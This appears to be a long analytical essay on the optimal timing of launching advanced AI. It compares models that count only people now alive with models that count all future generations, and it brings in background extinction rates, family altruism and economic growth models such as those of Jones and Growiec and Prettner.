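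Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity. In the model, a constant background risk will eventually destroy humanity, so launching at some point is always better than waiting forever. As long as waiting is itself dangerous, even someone who counts the whole future should not demand near-certainty that a launch will be safe.

The wait also has an upper limit, however well safety research goes. Launching today at a risk of 50% gives humanity a 50% chance of survival. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, humanity has the same chance of surviving 693 years, so a longer delay could not improve its odds even if it made the launch perfectly safe.

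Reaching the threshold is not always a sufficient reason to launch. If safety research stalls for ten years until better tools arrive, the formula can favor launching during the lull even though waiting for the tools might give better odds. At the 0.1% rate, a ten-year lull reduces humanity's chances by about 1%, while a person with a 2.5% yearly risk of death has a 22% chance of dying in that time. Counting future generations therefore makes it easier to justify waiting through slow or uneven research.

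### The two rules on the same inputs

The launch threshold for people now alive was (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r). If a successful launch let people live forever, m1 would be zero and the threshold would become m0/(m0 + r). This is Binder's formula with the individual mortality rate in place of the background extinction rate. Nearly all of the disagreement between the two models comes from this substitution. In Bostrom's model, a living person has a 2.5% chance of dying each year before the launch, while in Binder's example humanity has a 0.1% chance of going extinct.

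With these two rates, the formulas give the following delays.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 5%: people now alive | Starting risk 5%: whole future | Starting risk 50%: people now alive | Starting risk 50%: whole future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 170 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 16 years | 9.4 years | 38 years |
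| 50% | 7 months | 5.1 years | 3.9 years | 8.4 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 2.1 years | 1.7 years | 3.1 years |

At 10% yearly progress, counting future generations lowers the threshold from about 19% to about 1%. The two rules differ most when progress is slow and the risk is high. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, an immediate launch is best for people now alive, but waiting 170 years gives humanity the best odds. When research removes nine-tenths of the risk each year, the rules' launch dates differ by less than a year and a half.

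The low extinction rate also explains why the whole-future rule can produce such long delays. For a starting risk of 50%, the longest delay that any steady rate of progress can justify is about 0.23/d years, where d is the annual background extinction rate. This gives 232 years if d is 0.1% and 23 years if it is 1%. Replacing d with the 2.5% individual death rate gives about nine years, close to the limit when only people now alive are counted.

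Each group loses something if the launch happens on the other's preferred date. The results below assume the same 50% starting risk, 10% progress and 0.1% background rate.

| Launch after | Humanity's chance of coming through | Life expectancy of people now alive |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 50% | 700 years |
| 9.4 years | 81% | 910 years |
| 25 years | 94% | 740 years |
| 38 years | 95% | 560 years |

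Delaying the launch from the second date to the last raises humanity's chances of survival by about 15 percentage points but shortens the life expectancy of people now alive by more than a third. At today's rate, about 1.8 billion people would die during those 28 extra years. If only the 8.2 billion people on Earth at the time of the launch counted, the 15-point gain would save about 1.2 billion lives in expectation. The case for the longer wait therefore depends on counting later generations.

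The last 13 years of the wait add only 1.4 percentage points. Someone who gives some weight to both groups might stop at 25 years, since people now alive would gain about 180 years each. But at the exchange rate in "Astronomical Waste", 1.4 points are worth 14 million years of delay, so someone who accepts that rate would wait the full 38 years.

Part of the gap comes from Bostrom's assumption of a constant death rate. A more realistic rate would lengthen the wait calculated for people now alive, but it would not change the whole-future date, which does not depend on individual deaths.

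### The danger of waiting

The models' results now depend mostly on the background extinction rate, and estimates of it vary enormously. The lowest cover only natural causes. *Extinction of the human species* reports a calculation, based on the survival of the whole genus *Homo*, that puts the yearly risk below 1 in 870,000. Our own species' shorter record gives a much higher ceiling of 1 in 14,000. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risk, cautions that modern civilisation has weaknesses earlier humans did not share, so a natural shock could now do more damage.

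Human activity probably adds much more danger, but it is unclear how much of it is a danger of extinction. The review finds that nuclear war and environmental damage could be catastrophic but are not plausible ways to kill everyone. The risk from engineered diseases is more contested. Ord puts the chance that they cause an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 30, but that category includes permanent collapse as well as extinction. Other specialists cited in the review consider extinction from engineered diseases extremely unlikely, and the philosopher David Thorstad has criticised Ord's figure as too high.

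McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, uses Ord's figures to compare the risk of delaying advanced AI with the risk of launching it. Dangers that accumulate steadily, such as asteroids, nuclear war and climate change, add about 0.003% a year. He guesses that a launch in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of catastrophe and that each year of safety research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. On those numbers, a year of research removes about 300 times as much risk as a year of waiting adds. If these steady dangers were the only ones besides AI, McAleese thinks humanity could wait a thousand years without accumulating much risk.

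New technologies are a greater concern. McAleese adds Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics, unforeseen dangers and other human-made risks, and gets about 8% for the century, close to Ord's 10% for AI itself. Spread evenly over a hundred years, the 8% comes to a little under 0.09% a year, so Binder's 0.1% is close to Ord's estimates.

Forecasters give lower numbers. In the tournament described in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%. The median "superforecaster", someone with an unusually accurate forecasting record, put it at 1%. These totals include AI, so the risk from everything else, averaged over the rest of the century, is at most 0.08% a year by the experts' estimate and 0.013% by the superforecasters'.

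With a 50% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, the estimates lead to these thresholds and delays.

| Basis for the background extinction rate | Yearly rate | Launch threshold | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural causes, from the record of *Homo* | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 102 years |
| McAleese's steadily accumulating dangers | 0.003% | 0.03% | 71 years |
| Median superforecaster, all causes | 0.013% | 0.12% | 57 years |
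| Median expert, all causes | 0.08% | 0.7% | 40 years |
| Ord's non-AI risks, as McAleese adds them | 0.09% | 0.8% | 39 years |
| A much more dangerous world | 1% | 8.7% | 17 years |

A tenfold drop in the annual background risk adds only about 22 years to the wait, because safety research would cut the launch risk by nine-tenths in that time. Estimates of the background risk that differ enormously therefore lead to delays that differ much less. All the published estimates in the table imply that waiting several decades is best if research keeps removing a tenth of the remaining launch risk each year. The longest delays are the least trustworthy, since they depend on progress continuing at the same pace for a century and leaving a risk of one in many thousands.

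McAleese instead assumes that the risk falls by a full point every year, in which case it reaches zero after 50 years and humanity should wait until then. He mentions that research may run into diminishing returns but guesses that other factors, such as a growing number of researchers, will offset them. Yet going from 2% to 1% would probably take longer than going from 50% to 49%. If progress starts at a point a year and slows in proportion to the remaining risk, the best delay under the whole-future rule is longer, about 118 years at a 0.1% background rate, and a risk of almost 5% still remains at launch.

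### Dangers that come all at once

The background rate may change over time. *Extinction of the human species* describes a 2024 call by leading biologists to stop work towards "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in existing life. Such bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. According to the review, technologies that nobody has yet developed are perhaps the greatest direct risk of extinction.

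McAleese treats such technologies as one-time risks, like AI, which creates an argument for launching AI first. If superintelligence can protect humanity from the others, an early launch means facing one dangerous transition instead of several. But it also leaves less time for safety research.

Suppose a dangerous form of biotechnology will arrive in 20 years, with a 1 in 30 chance of destroying humanity. The AI risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, so it is 6% just before the biotechnology arrives. Launching AI then gives humanity a 94% chance of survival. If humanity waits another 20 years, it must first survive the biotechnology, but the AI risk falls below 1%. The overall chance of survival is then 96%, so waiting is better. If the biotechnology carried a 10% risk instead, waiting would give only an 89% chance, and the best time to launch would be just before the biotechnology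 arrived.

McAleese prefers to avoid this choice by slowing all dangerous technologies together and speeding up protective ones. This would give researchers time to work on AI safety without leaving humanity to face the other technologies unaided. He admits that the coordination this requires may be hard to achieve.

### When the whole-future rule favours speed

Counting all future generations does not always favor a long delay. If safety research achieves nothing, waiting only adds danger, and the threshold of AI risk above which waiting is worthwhile rises to 100%. With a starting risk of 50%, waiting is worthwhile only if the rate of safety progress is higher than the background extinction rate. With a starting risk of 5%, the rate of progress must be at least 19 times the extinction rate, because there is less risk for research to remove and more to lose from an early extinction.

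A higher background risk also shortens the wait. The whole-future threshold would rise to the level for people now alive only if the background rate were about 2.4% a year, which would give humanity an even chance of lasting another 29 years. That rate is far above the published estimates, though it might describe a short crisis in which nearly finished AI systems helped many people make biological weapons.

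Delay can also make the launch more dangerous. If computer chips become cheaper while governments hold AI back, more groups will be able to build superintelligence when the restraint ends. McAleese thinks this would intensify competition and bring in small developers with no safety teams. A war between major powers could have a similar effect. These developments reduce r in the formula and could make it negative, in which case waiting is worse in every respect.

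The models also assume that success removes every later danger of extinction. If danger remains at a yearly rate of d1, and each year of humanity's existence is equally valuable, the threshold becomes (d − d1)/(d + r), which has the same form as the threshold for people now alive. If a launch only halved a background rate of 0.1%, the threshold would fall to about 0.5% and the best delay would grow from 38 years to 44. If a launch made humanity no safer and life no better, no risk would be worth taking.

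Other ways of reducing the background danger, such as better defences against engineered diseases, would also weaken the case for an eventual launch, because humanity could wait longer at the same risk. Binder's conclusion that some gamble is always better than waiting forever holds only if the yearly danger never falls close to zero.

### Launches by self-interested actors

The people who control a launch may not be trying to maximise humanity's chances. Binder points out that most actors care more about their own survival, or that of their ideals or descendants. A government might put its own yearly risk of destruction in a nuclear war near 1%, even if the war would leave most of humanity alive. At 10% yearly safety progress, its threshold is about 9%, compared with about 1% for humanity.

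Binder concludes that sharing a safety technique can increase total risk. Suppose the government is waiting to launch because the probability of catastrophe is 12%. Researchers then publish a technique that cuts the probability to 8%, and the government launches at once. Humanity would have done better to keep the technique and continue waiting.

But the harm depends on what would have happened without the technique. If the government faced no other restraint, it would have launched anyway about three years later, when the risk reached 8.7%, so the technique would have made the launch slightly safer. The technique would have increased the total risk if other countries could have used those three years to negotiate a treaty that delayed the launch until the risk reached humanity's threshold. The combined chance of extinction from waiting and launching would then have been about 3%.

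A technique can also do harm by using up the easy research. If it cut the risk from 25% to 15% but halved the rate of later progress, the government's threshold would rise to about 16%, so the government would launch immediately at 15% risk. Without the technique, it would have waited about ten years and launched at 8.7%. Binder's warning is therefore strongest where a new technique leaves little progress to wait for, or where waiting would let more careful people make the decision.

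*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries competing to build superintelligence and finds that each has a threshold of catastrophic risk above which pausing is its best response for purely selfish reasons. The thresholds depend on how far apart the competitors are in capability. This is compatible with Binder's argument, which concerns lower risks at which a selfish actor is willing to launch even though humanity would be better off waiting.

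The model's 15% risk of catastrophe is based on surveys of AI researchers and covers both extinction and permanent loss of human control. If the whole 15% were a risk of extinction and research removed a tenth of it each year, an immediate launch would be best under Bostrom's rule for people now alive. The government facing a nuclear threat would wait about five years, and humanity's chances would be best after a 26-year wait.

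## Counting children, grandchildren and later descendants

Suppose a woman wants a long life for herself and her grandson, and hopes he will have children one day. Neither timing rule fits her, because the rule for people now alive ignores her great-grandchildren, and the whole-future rule ignores whether she or her grandson lives to see the launch. The delay she would choose depends on which relatives she has in mind, since only the living ones age during the delay.

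### Old and young relatives

In the worked example, where a 50% risk falls by a tenth each year, a grandfather with 15 years left to live does best with a delay of 2.5 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 38%. A small child with 75 years left does best with a delay of about 15 years, which brings the risk down to 11%.

If the launch is delayed until the child's date, the grandfather's life expectancy falls from about 730 years to 480. Launching on the grandfather's date instead lowers the child's from about 1,040 years to 840.

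These delays assume that each person's death rate stays constant, which badly overstates what a child loses by waiting. A constant rate that leaves 75 years of life on average means a 1.3% chance of dying every year. Bostrom puts the actual rate for healthy people aged 20 to 25 in developed countries at 0.05% to 0.08%, about a twentieth of that. With the death rates in the American life table, a boy of five would do best to wait about 32 years, by which time the launch risk would be below 2%. A man of 70 would wait about six years instead of 2.5, because his death rate starts at only a little over 2%, though it climbs quickly. Realistic death rates lengthen both delays and widen the gap between them from 12 years to about 26.

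Love between relatives might narrow that gap. Bostrom considers people whose own interests include the welfare of those they care about. A grandfather may accept a later launch for his grandchild's sake, but the grandchild may want an earlier one for the grandfather's sake. Bostrom guesses that these effects are "roughly a wash". He sees no clear effect from friendship either, since many friends of the very old have died and the very young have not yet made many.

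The arithmetic supports him when two people care equally about each other. Suppose the grandfather and the child in the constant-rate example each value a year of the other's life as much as a year of their own. Both then want a delay of 6.7 years, which maximises their combined life expectancy. A planner who added up their life expectancies would choose the same delay if they were strangers. Including their concern for each other doubles the value of every year of life in the total, so it changes the delay each of them wants but not the best delay overall.

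But a three-year-old has no views on how long her grandfather will live. If he values her years as much as his own and she places no value on his, her years count twice in the sum and the best delay rises to about nine years. Bostrom offers no evidence that the young care as much about the old as the old care about them. If they care less, including people's concern for their relatives in the calculation favours a longer delay.

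Bostrom does find that people's concern for one another favours slightly more delay if society gives priority to the worse off. A planner who gives extra weight to the old because they have little time left also gives extra weight to what they want, including long lives for their grandchildren. In the two-person example, counting the grandfather's interests double shortens the best delay from 6.7 years to 4.9 if he and the child are indifferent to each other, but only to 6.1 if each values the other's years at half their own. The difference is a little over a year, even though the two people's remaining lives differ by sixty years, and Bostrom calls the effect "quite subtle and second-order".

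### Relatives who do not exist yet

Concern between living relatives can cancel out because a grandchild can love a grandfather back. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's argument covers only people alive today. Haggstrom cares about future generations, and Bostrom's analysis does not account for that concern.

The objection is correct, and it affects when to launch advanced AI. Someone who cares about an unborn great-grandchild has a reason to want a safer launch and little reason to hurry. The great-grandchild may one day love her parents and want them to live, but a tally of what living people want doesn't include her wishes. Concern for the unborn is therefore almost entirely a reason to wait.

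There are exceptions. A woman of 45 who hopes new medicine will let her have children may never have them if the launch is delayed by ten years.

Bostrom's claim that family concern is a "wash", meaning that it cancels out, applies to living relatives and not to the unborn. In a footnote, he lists preferences about possible future generations among the reasons people's stated wishes may differ from their narrow self-interest. In the forum discussion, he left people's wish for the world not to end to a future analysis of existential risk.

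A person who cares about her future grandchildren usually cares about whoever they turn out to be, so she would still care about them if a different launch date for advanced AI changed which children are born.

### Weighting descendants by relatedness

The strength of this pull depends on how quickly concern fades from one generation to the next. One possible measure is genetic relatedness, the expected share of genes that two relatives have in common through descent. It is one-half for a child, one-quarter for a grandchild and one-eighth for a great-grandchild.

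The number of descendants may grow as the weights shrink. If every couple has two children, a person has two children who count for half a life each, four grandchildren who count for a quarter each, and eight great-grandchildren who count for an eighth each. Each generation therefore counts for one whole life in total, however far in the future it is.

Each generation of descendants counts for less than the one before if couples have fewer than two children. If every couple has n children, the kth generation counts for (n/2)^k lives. With 1.5 children per couple, the children count for 0.75 of a life, the grandchildren for 0.56 and the great-grandchildren for 0.42. All generations of descendants combined count for three lives, or for one life if every couple has one child.

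This total is an example of the *weight on the future*, w, which expresses how much a person values humanity's continuing as a multiple of the value of her own long life after a successful launch. For a young adult who has no children yet but expects an average number of descendants, relatedness gives

w = n/(2 − n)

as long as n is below two. At exactly two children per couple, w rises by one with every generation that humanity survives.

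Separate family lines cannot keep doubling forever. If each descendant had two children, a person's family tree would have about 8.6 billion places in the 33rd generation, more than the number of people now alive. The same people would fill many of those places, so concern for one's own descendants gradually becomes a thinly spread concern for nearly everyone.

A child has two parents who each give her a weight of one-half, and a grandchild has four grandparents who each give her a quarter, so each future person receives a total weight of one from any complete generation of her ancestors. If everyone alive weighted their descendants this way, a planner who only added up what living people wanted would count each unborn person at least as much as a living one. The rule for people now alive would then come close to the whole-future rule, even though the unborn had no claim of their own.

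But the premise is doubtful. Biologists use relatedness to explain which kinds of self-sacrifice natural selection favours, not to measure what people value. Weighting people by relatedness would give an adopted child no weight and an identical twin as much weight as oneself. Most people also probably don't care as much about their 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation, combined, as they do about themselves.

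### Caring through one's children

Economists have a different way of extending concern to later generations, called dynastic altruism. In a 1974 paper on government debt, Robert Barro assumed that parents care about how well their children's lives go, and that the children will care about their own children in the same way. A parent who directly cares only about her children then has an indirect stake in every later generation, because her children's welfare depends partly on her grandchildren's, and so on.

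Becker and Barro (1988), in *A Reformulation of the Economic Theory of Fertility*, used it to explain how many children people have. In its simplest form, a parent's welfare U0 is the value of her own life, v0, plus the welfare U1 of each of her n children multiplied by a weight a:

U0 = v0 + a × n × U1.

Each child's welfare has the same form. Replacing U1, then U2, and so on gives

U0 = v0 + (a × n) × v1 + (a × n)² × v2 + …

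Heckman (2020), in lecture notes on the model, points out that the weight on each child therefore also sets the rate at which a family discounts later generations. Take a mother of two who values each child's welfare at 0.3 of her own. Her children together count for 0.6 of her own life, her four grandchildren for 0.36 and her eight great-grandchildren for about 0.22. With 30 years between generations, this is like discounting the family's future by 1.7% a year. If every generation does the same and all the lives are equally good, her weight on the future is

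w = (a × n)/(1 − a × n) = 1.5.

Small differences in parental concern compound over the generations. If each parent has two children and values each child's welfare at 0.45 of their own, then w, the total weight on all descendants, is 9. At 0.3, it is only 1.5. At 0.5, the weights match genetic relatedness, and each generation as a whole counts as much as the one before.

Someone who weights descendants by relatedness cares about distant ones directly, whereas in the dynastic model she cares about them only because each generation cares about its own children. If her son does not want children, or would not care how their lives went, her stake in the family's future ends with him. A person without children has no dynastic reason to worry about extinction. Many childless people worry about it anyway, which suggests that concern for family is only part of people's stake in humanity's future.

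In these models, parents choose how many children to have. They have another child as long as the benefit to them exceeds the cost of raising it. Falling birth rates may therefore reflect more expensive child-rearing, and do not necessarily show that people care less about posterity. *Fertility Choice in a Model of Economic Growth* (Becker and Barro, 1989) extended the analysis to a closed economy, where population growth also affects wages and interest rates.

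A successful launch could also change n. In the 1988 model of an open economy, faster technical progress lowers fertility. If the same held after a launch that greatly sped up technology, people would have fewer descendants and w would be smaller. But the model describes ordinary lifetimes, and people who stayed fertile for centuries might have far more children.

### People born during a delay

At 135 million births a year, about 675 million children will be born in the next five years. They will exist whether advanced AI is launched in five years or in ten, so anyone who counts people who will exist under either option should include them when comparing the two.

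The status of children who would be born between year five and year ten is less certain. They will almost certainly be born if the launch comes in year ten. After a launch in year five, children will be born in those years only if the launch succeeds, and most of them will be different children.

Waiting a few years does little harm to either group, since young children in most countries have a low risk of death. The launch date matters to them mostly because it affects whether the launch succeeds. In a sum of expected life-years, each of them therefore adds roughly 1,400 years times the chance of success, as a member of a later generation would.

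The 1.35 billion people born over the next ten years equal about 16% of today's population. Counting them equally with people now alive gives a w of about 0.16 for the population as a whole. Even counting only these births lengthens the best delay in the worked case from 9.4 years to 10.8. At a constant 135 million births a year, counting everyone born over the next 61 years would give a w of 1.

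### Adding humanity's future to one's own

The two timing rules can be combined for a person who cares about both her own survival and humanity's. Let E(t) be her life expectancy if the launch comes after t years, and W(t) humanity's chance of coming through both the wait and the launch. A successful launch gives her a life of 1/m1, or 1,400 years, and she values humanity's survival at w such lives. She wants the date that maximises

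E(t) + w × W(t)/m1.

Let S be her chance of surviving until the launch, e^(−m0 × t), and D humanity's chance of avoiding other causes of extinction until then, e^(−d × t). The best date is when the catastrophe probability falls to

p* = [S × (m0 − m1) + w × D × d] / [S × (m0 + r) + w × D × (d + r)].

This is a weighted average of the two earlier thresholds. When w is zero, it equals the threshold for people now alive, and as w grows, it approaches the whole-future threshold. Because S and D change with the date, the answer has to be computed numerically. The following results use the worked case, with 40 years of life left and a background extinction rate of 0.1% a year.

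| Weight on the future (w) | Best delay | Risk at launch | Own life expectancy | Humanity's chance of coming through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.4 years | 19% | 910 years | 81% |
| 1 | 16 years | 9% | 860 years | 90% |
| 3 | 23 years | 4% | 770 years | 94% |
| 10 | 31 years | 2% | 650 years | 95% |
| Very large | 38 years | 1% | 560 years | 95% |

Most of the gain in humanity's chance comes from the first unit of concern for the future. A wait of 9.4 years maximizes the person's own life expectancy, so waiting another year reduces it by almost nothing but raises humanity's chance by nearly two percentage points. Even slight concern for the future is therefore a reason to wait longer. Raising w from 0 to 1 takes about 50 years off her life expectancy of 910 and adds nine percentage points to humanity's chance. Raising it from 10 to a very large value takes off another 90 years and adds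 less than half a point.

Concern for the future also brings the old and the young closer together.

| Weight on the future (w) | Grandfather with 15 years left | Average person with 40 years left | Child with 75 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 years | 9.4 years | 15 years |
| 1 | 9.6 years | 16 years | 21 years |
| 10 | 32 years | 31 years | 33 years |

When w is 10, their personal interests hardly affect the date. The grandfather would probably be dead before a launch decades from now, so once he has accepted a long delay for humanity's sake, he loses very little from a few more years.

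When a planner adds up everyone's wishes, only the average w matters. If one person in ten has a w of 10 and everyone else has a w of 0, the average is 1 and the best delay is about 16 years. A vote could turn out differently, because nine people in ten would want the shorter delay. Haggstrom would require the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before a launch. Under such a rule, the outcome also depends on how concern is spread among people.

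### How modest a weight of one is

A w of 1 is a large weight, because the unit is a life of 1,400 years. Suppose a woman with 40 years left would just be willing to give up all of them to save humanity from certain extinction after her death. Most people would call that heroic, but 40 years is a thirty-fifth of 1,400, so her w is about 0.03. Her concern lengthens the best delay by only three months.

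The result changes a great deal if she discounts her own later years. At 3% a year, 40 years of life are worth more than half as much to her as 1,400 years. The same willingness to die for humanity then implies a w of about 0.56. If she doesn't also discount humanity's survival, her best delay grows from 11.3 years to about 17. How long ordinary concern for posterity should delay a launch therefore depends heavily on how much people would value a life many times longer than today's.

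Family-based weights avoid some of this difficulty because they compare a descendant's long life with one's own. A mother who values each of her children at 0.3 of herself can apply that fraction whether they all live for 80 years or 1,400. But she may not value centuries of extra life in the same way for people she will never meet.

The background rate, d, also depends on what she cares about. For humanity as a whole, d is the yearly chance of extinction. If she cares only about her own descendants, she should instead use the yearly chance that her family line ends, which is higher because a nuclear war could kill all her relatives while other people survive to rebuild. If that chance is 1%, a w of 1 gives a delay of about 12 years instead of 16, and even a very large w gives only about 17.

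Unlike the simpler models, the mixed model also gives a different launch date when it is rerun in later years, even if the rates stay the same. The average person with a w of 1 plans today for a launch in 16.3 years, partly because she may be dead by then and would still want humanity to survive. But anyone who reconsiders the plan later is still alive, and so gives her own survival full weight again. If people alive at the time always make the decision, they will launch after 14.6 years, when the risk is 10.7%. With a w of 10, they will launch after 27 years instead of 31. To keep to the original date, they would have to respect the wishes of people who had died during the wait.

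## Economic models of growth, extinction risk and later generations

The timing models above measure a launch in years of life or in humanity's chance of survival, and include wealth only as a rough weight on how good a year is. Economists start from consumption, meaning everything people buy and use, and ask how large a chance of extinction is worth accepting for faster growth. In their models, an imaginary planner makes this choice by adding up everyone's welfare over time.

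### What the planner adds up

In the standard form, the planner maximises the sum, over every future year t, of

e^(−ρt) × N(t) × u(c(t)).

N(t) is the number of people alive in year t, and c(t) is consumption per person. The utility function u converts consumption into welfare, and ρ is the rate of pure time preference. The sum covers all future years, so it includes everyone who will ever live, but it gives people less weight the later they live. If ρ is 3% a year, a person living a century from now counts for a twentieth as much as someone living today.

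Population growth lowers the effective discount rate for a planner who adds up everyone's welfare. If the population grows by 1% a year, a 3% discount rate becomes an effective rate of 2%. A planner who cares about average welfare leaves out population size, N(t), and keeps the full 3%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) covers both cases by writing the effective rate as ρ − ν × n, where ρ is the discount rate, n is population growth, and ν ranges from 0 for average welfare to 1 for total welfare.

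The usual utility function is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ),

with death set at zero. The curvature, γ, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. (Bostrom used the same letter for the diminishing value of extra years of life.) When γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + log c. Every doubling of consumption then adds the same amount of welfare, and there is no upper limit. When γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the last, and no amount of wealth can lift a year of life above ū.

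Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, sets the scale of utility using the value that Americans put on avoiding a risk of death. That value implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times a year's consumption of $40,000. If γ is 2, a year at today's American standard of living then has a utility of 6, and a year of infinite consumption has a utility of 7.

### Running AI for a limited time

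In a 2024 journal article, Stanford economist Charles Jones first considers an AI that raises consumption by 10% for every year it runs but has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. A planner can switch it off at any time and keep the gains.

Let g be the yearly growth rate, h the yearly extinction risk, and v the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as h × v is less than g. As people get richer, their lives become more valuable relative to consumption, so v rises. The planner stops the AI when v reaches g/h. In this example, v starts at 6 and the planner stops when it reaches 10.

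| Curvature (γ) | Best running time | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

With a curvature of 1, v rises so slowly that the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/h is 5. Because this is below 6, she never switches the AI on at any of these curvatures. Jones describes both risk figures as made up, so the table is useful for its pattern and not as an estimate.

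The population and the discount rate don't appear in the rule. Every generation enjoys the higher consumption if the AI works and loses everything if it fails, so counting more generations multiplies the gain and the loss equally. "Astronomical Waste" reached a different conclusion because it compared extinction with a delay, in which later generations lose only a few years at the start. Here, switching the AI off means giving up its growth forever. The amount of caution justified by concern for later generations therefore depends on whether the alternative to launching the AI is delaying it or never using it.

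Jones notes that the rule also implies that rich people should be more cautious than poor ones. With a curvature of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption. She would accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for 10% growth, while the average American would accept at most 1.7%. Later generations should also be more cautious if they are richer. With the same curvature, the AI in Jones's example is worth running for 4.5 years today, but after about 23 years of ordinary growth at 2%, people would be rich enough to refuse it.

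Jones's first model leaves out ordinary economic growth, so consumption stays constant without AI. *The AI Dilemma* (Houlden, 2024), an extension written for the Effective Altruism Forum, adds growth of 2% a year. In a case close to Jones's 40-year result, this reduces the optimal time to run the AI from 37 years to 15, because people keep getting richer after they switch it off.

### A one-time risk and longer lives

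Jones's second model is closer to the launch in the timing models. The planner decides once whether to adopt an AI that permanently raises growth from 2% to 10% but may kill everyone at the outset. Jones also tries an extreme case in which the AI delivers infinite consumption immediately, and he lets successful AI cut the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest chance of extinction the planner would accept.

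| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

If the utility function has a curvature of 2 or 3, the benefit of extra wealth has a ceiling, so even infinite wealth justifies only a small extinction risk. In lecture slides, Jones (2025) observes that people need a fourth flat-screen television less than they need more years to enjoy what they already have. Longer life raises the tolerable risk sharply because its benefit doesn't have this ceiling. If AI removes a risk of dying of cancer and adds an equal risk of dying in a catastrophe, a person's chance of survival stays the same.

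The figures just above 25% have a simple source. When extra consumption is worth almost nothing, the highest acceptable risk is

1 − (ρ' + m1)/(ρ' + m0),

where ρ' is the discount rate minus the birth rate, which Jones sets at 1%. With death rates of 1% before and 0.5% after, this gives 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%. The same formula, with Bostrom's death rates and a 3% discount, produced the 44% break-even risk for people now alive.

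Jones then gives later generations more weight by lowering ρ' to −0.45%, with the curvature at 2 and infinite consumption after the launch. If AI doesn't affect mortality, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, since more is at stake. But if AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%. Jones was surprised that caring more about the future could justify such a high risk.

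The 91% figure comes from population growth. Halving deaths while the birth rate per person stays fixed permanently raises annual population growth by half a percentage point, and a planner who hardly discounts the future gives nearly all the weight to the extra people. Jones answers that endless population growth isn't essential. If the same number of people are born each year and live twice as long, the population eventually doubles, and a planner who doesn't discount the future would accept a risk of up to 50%.

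That example still depends on the population doubling. If people lived longer but had fewer children, so that the population N(t) stayed the same, the planner would gain nothing from the lower death rate, and her acceptable risk would return to 3.1%. She adds up welfare year by year and is indifferent between one person who lives for 200 years and two who live for 100 each. A living person who hopes that medicine will save her own life does care which it is, so the medical argument for people now alive doesn't carry over directly to later generations.

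All of these risks are acceptable only if the alternative is never adopting AI. Jones concedes that it may be best to wait while safety work is still reducing the danger, and to apply his cutoffs once it can't be reduced further. He adds that his planner, like anyone who counts only expected deaths, treats extinction as no worse than the same number of separate deaths. People who disagree, he says, might set lower cutoffs.

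### Certain extinction at a known date

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, economists in Warsaw and Vienna, consider a case in which AI makes the economy grow enormously but is certain to end humanity after T years. They ask how large T would have to be for the planner to prefer this to slow growth that never ends.

In Growiec and Prettner's main example, the economy grows 1.75% a year without the AI and 30% with it, the discount rate is 3% and the curvature is 1.5. The planner accepts certain extinction only if it is at least 196 years away. Growiec and Prettner also calculate the highest chance of immediate extinction the planner would accept in return for lasting abundance.

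| Curvature | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20 years | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 42 years | 45% |
| 1.5 | 196 years | 0.28% |
| 2 | 379 years | 0.001% |

(Their discussion gives 0.0028% for the third case, but the value in their own results is 0.0028, which is 0.28%.)

The planner would accept the end of humanity at a distant enough date because she discounts the future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, all the time after year 196 makes up 0.28% of the total weight she puts on the future. With a curvature of 1.5, the AI's growth is also worth 0.28% of that total to her, so she would give up everything after year 196 to get it. For the same reason, 0.28% is the chance of immediate extinction she would accept. At a discount rate of 0.2%, the earliest date she would accept is 3,567 years away,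 and with no discounting she would reject every date.

The AI's growth is worth so little partly because of how the model measures welfare. Utility is zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and the published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. This figure appears to come from dividing a yearly income in dollars by a subsistence level of one dollar. People that far above subsistence already have over 99% of the most welfare that wealth could give them. A year of life would then be worth about 430 years of consumption, or 47,000 years if the utility function has a curvature of 2, whereas Jones estimates six.

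Setting the value of a year of life to six years of consumption, as Jones does, changes the answers a great deal. With a curvature of 1.5, the planner would accept a 16% chance of immediate extinction, or certain extinction after 63 years. With a curvature of 2, she would accept an 8% chance, or certain extinction after 85 years. Higher curvature still makes her more cautious, but the 196 years should not be read as a measure of how much people today value posterity.

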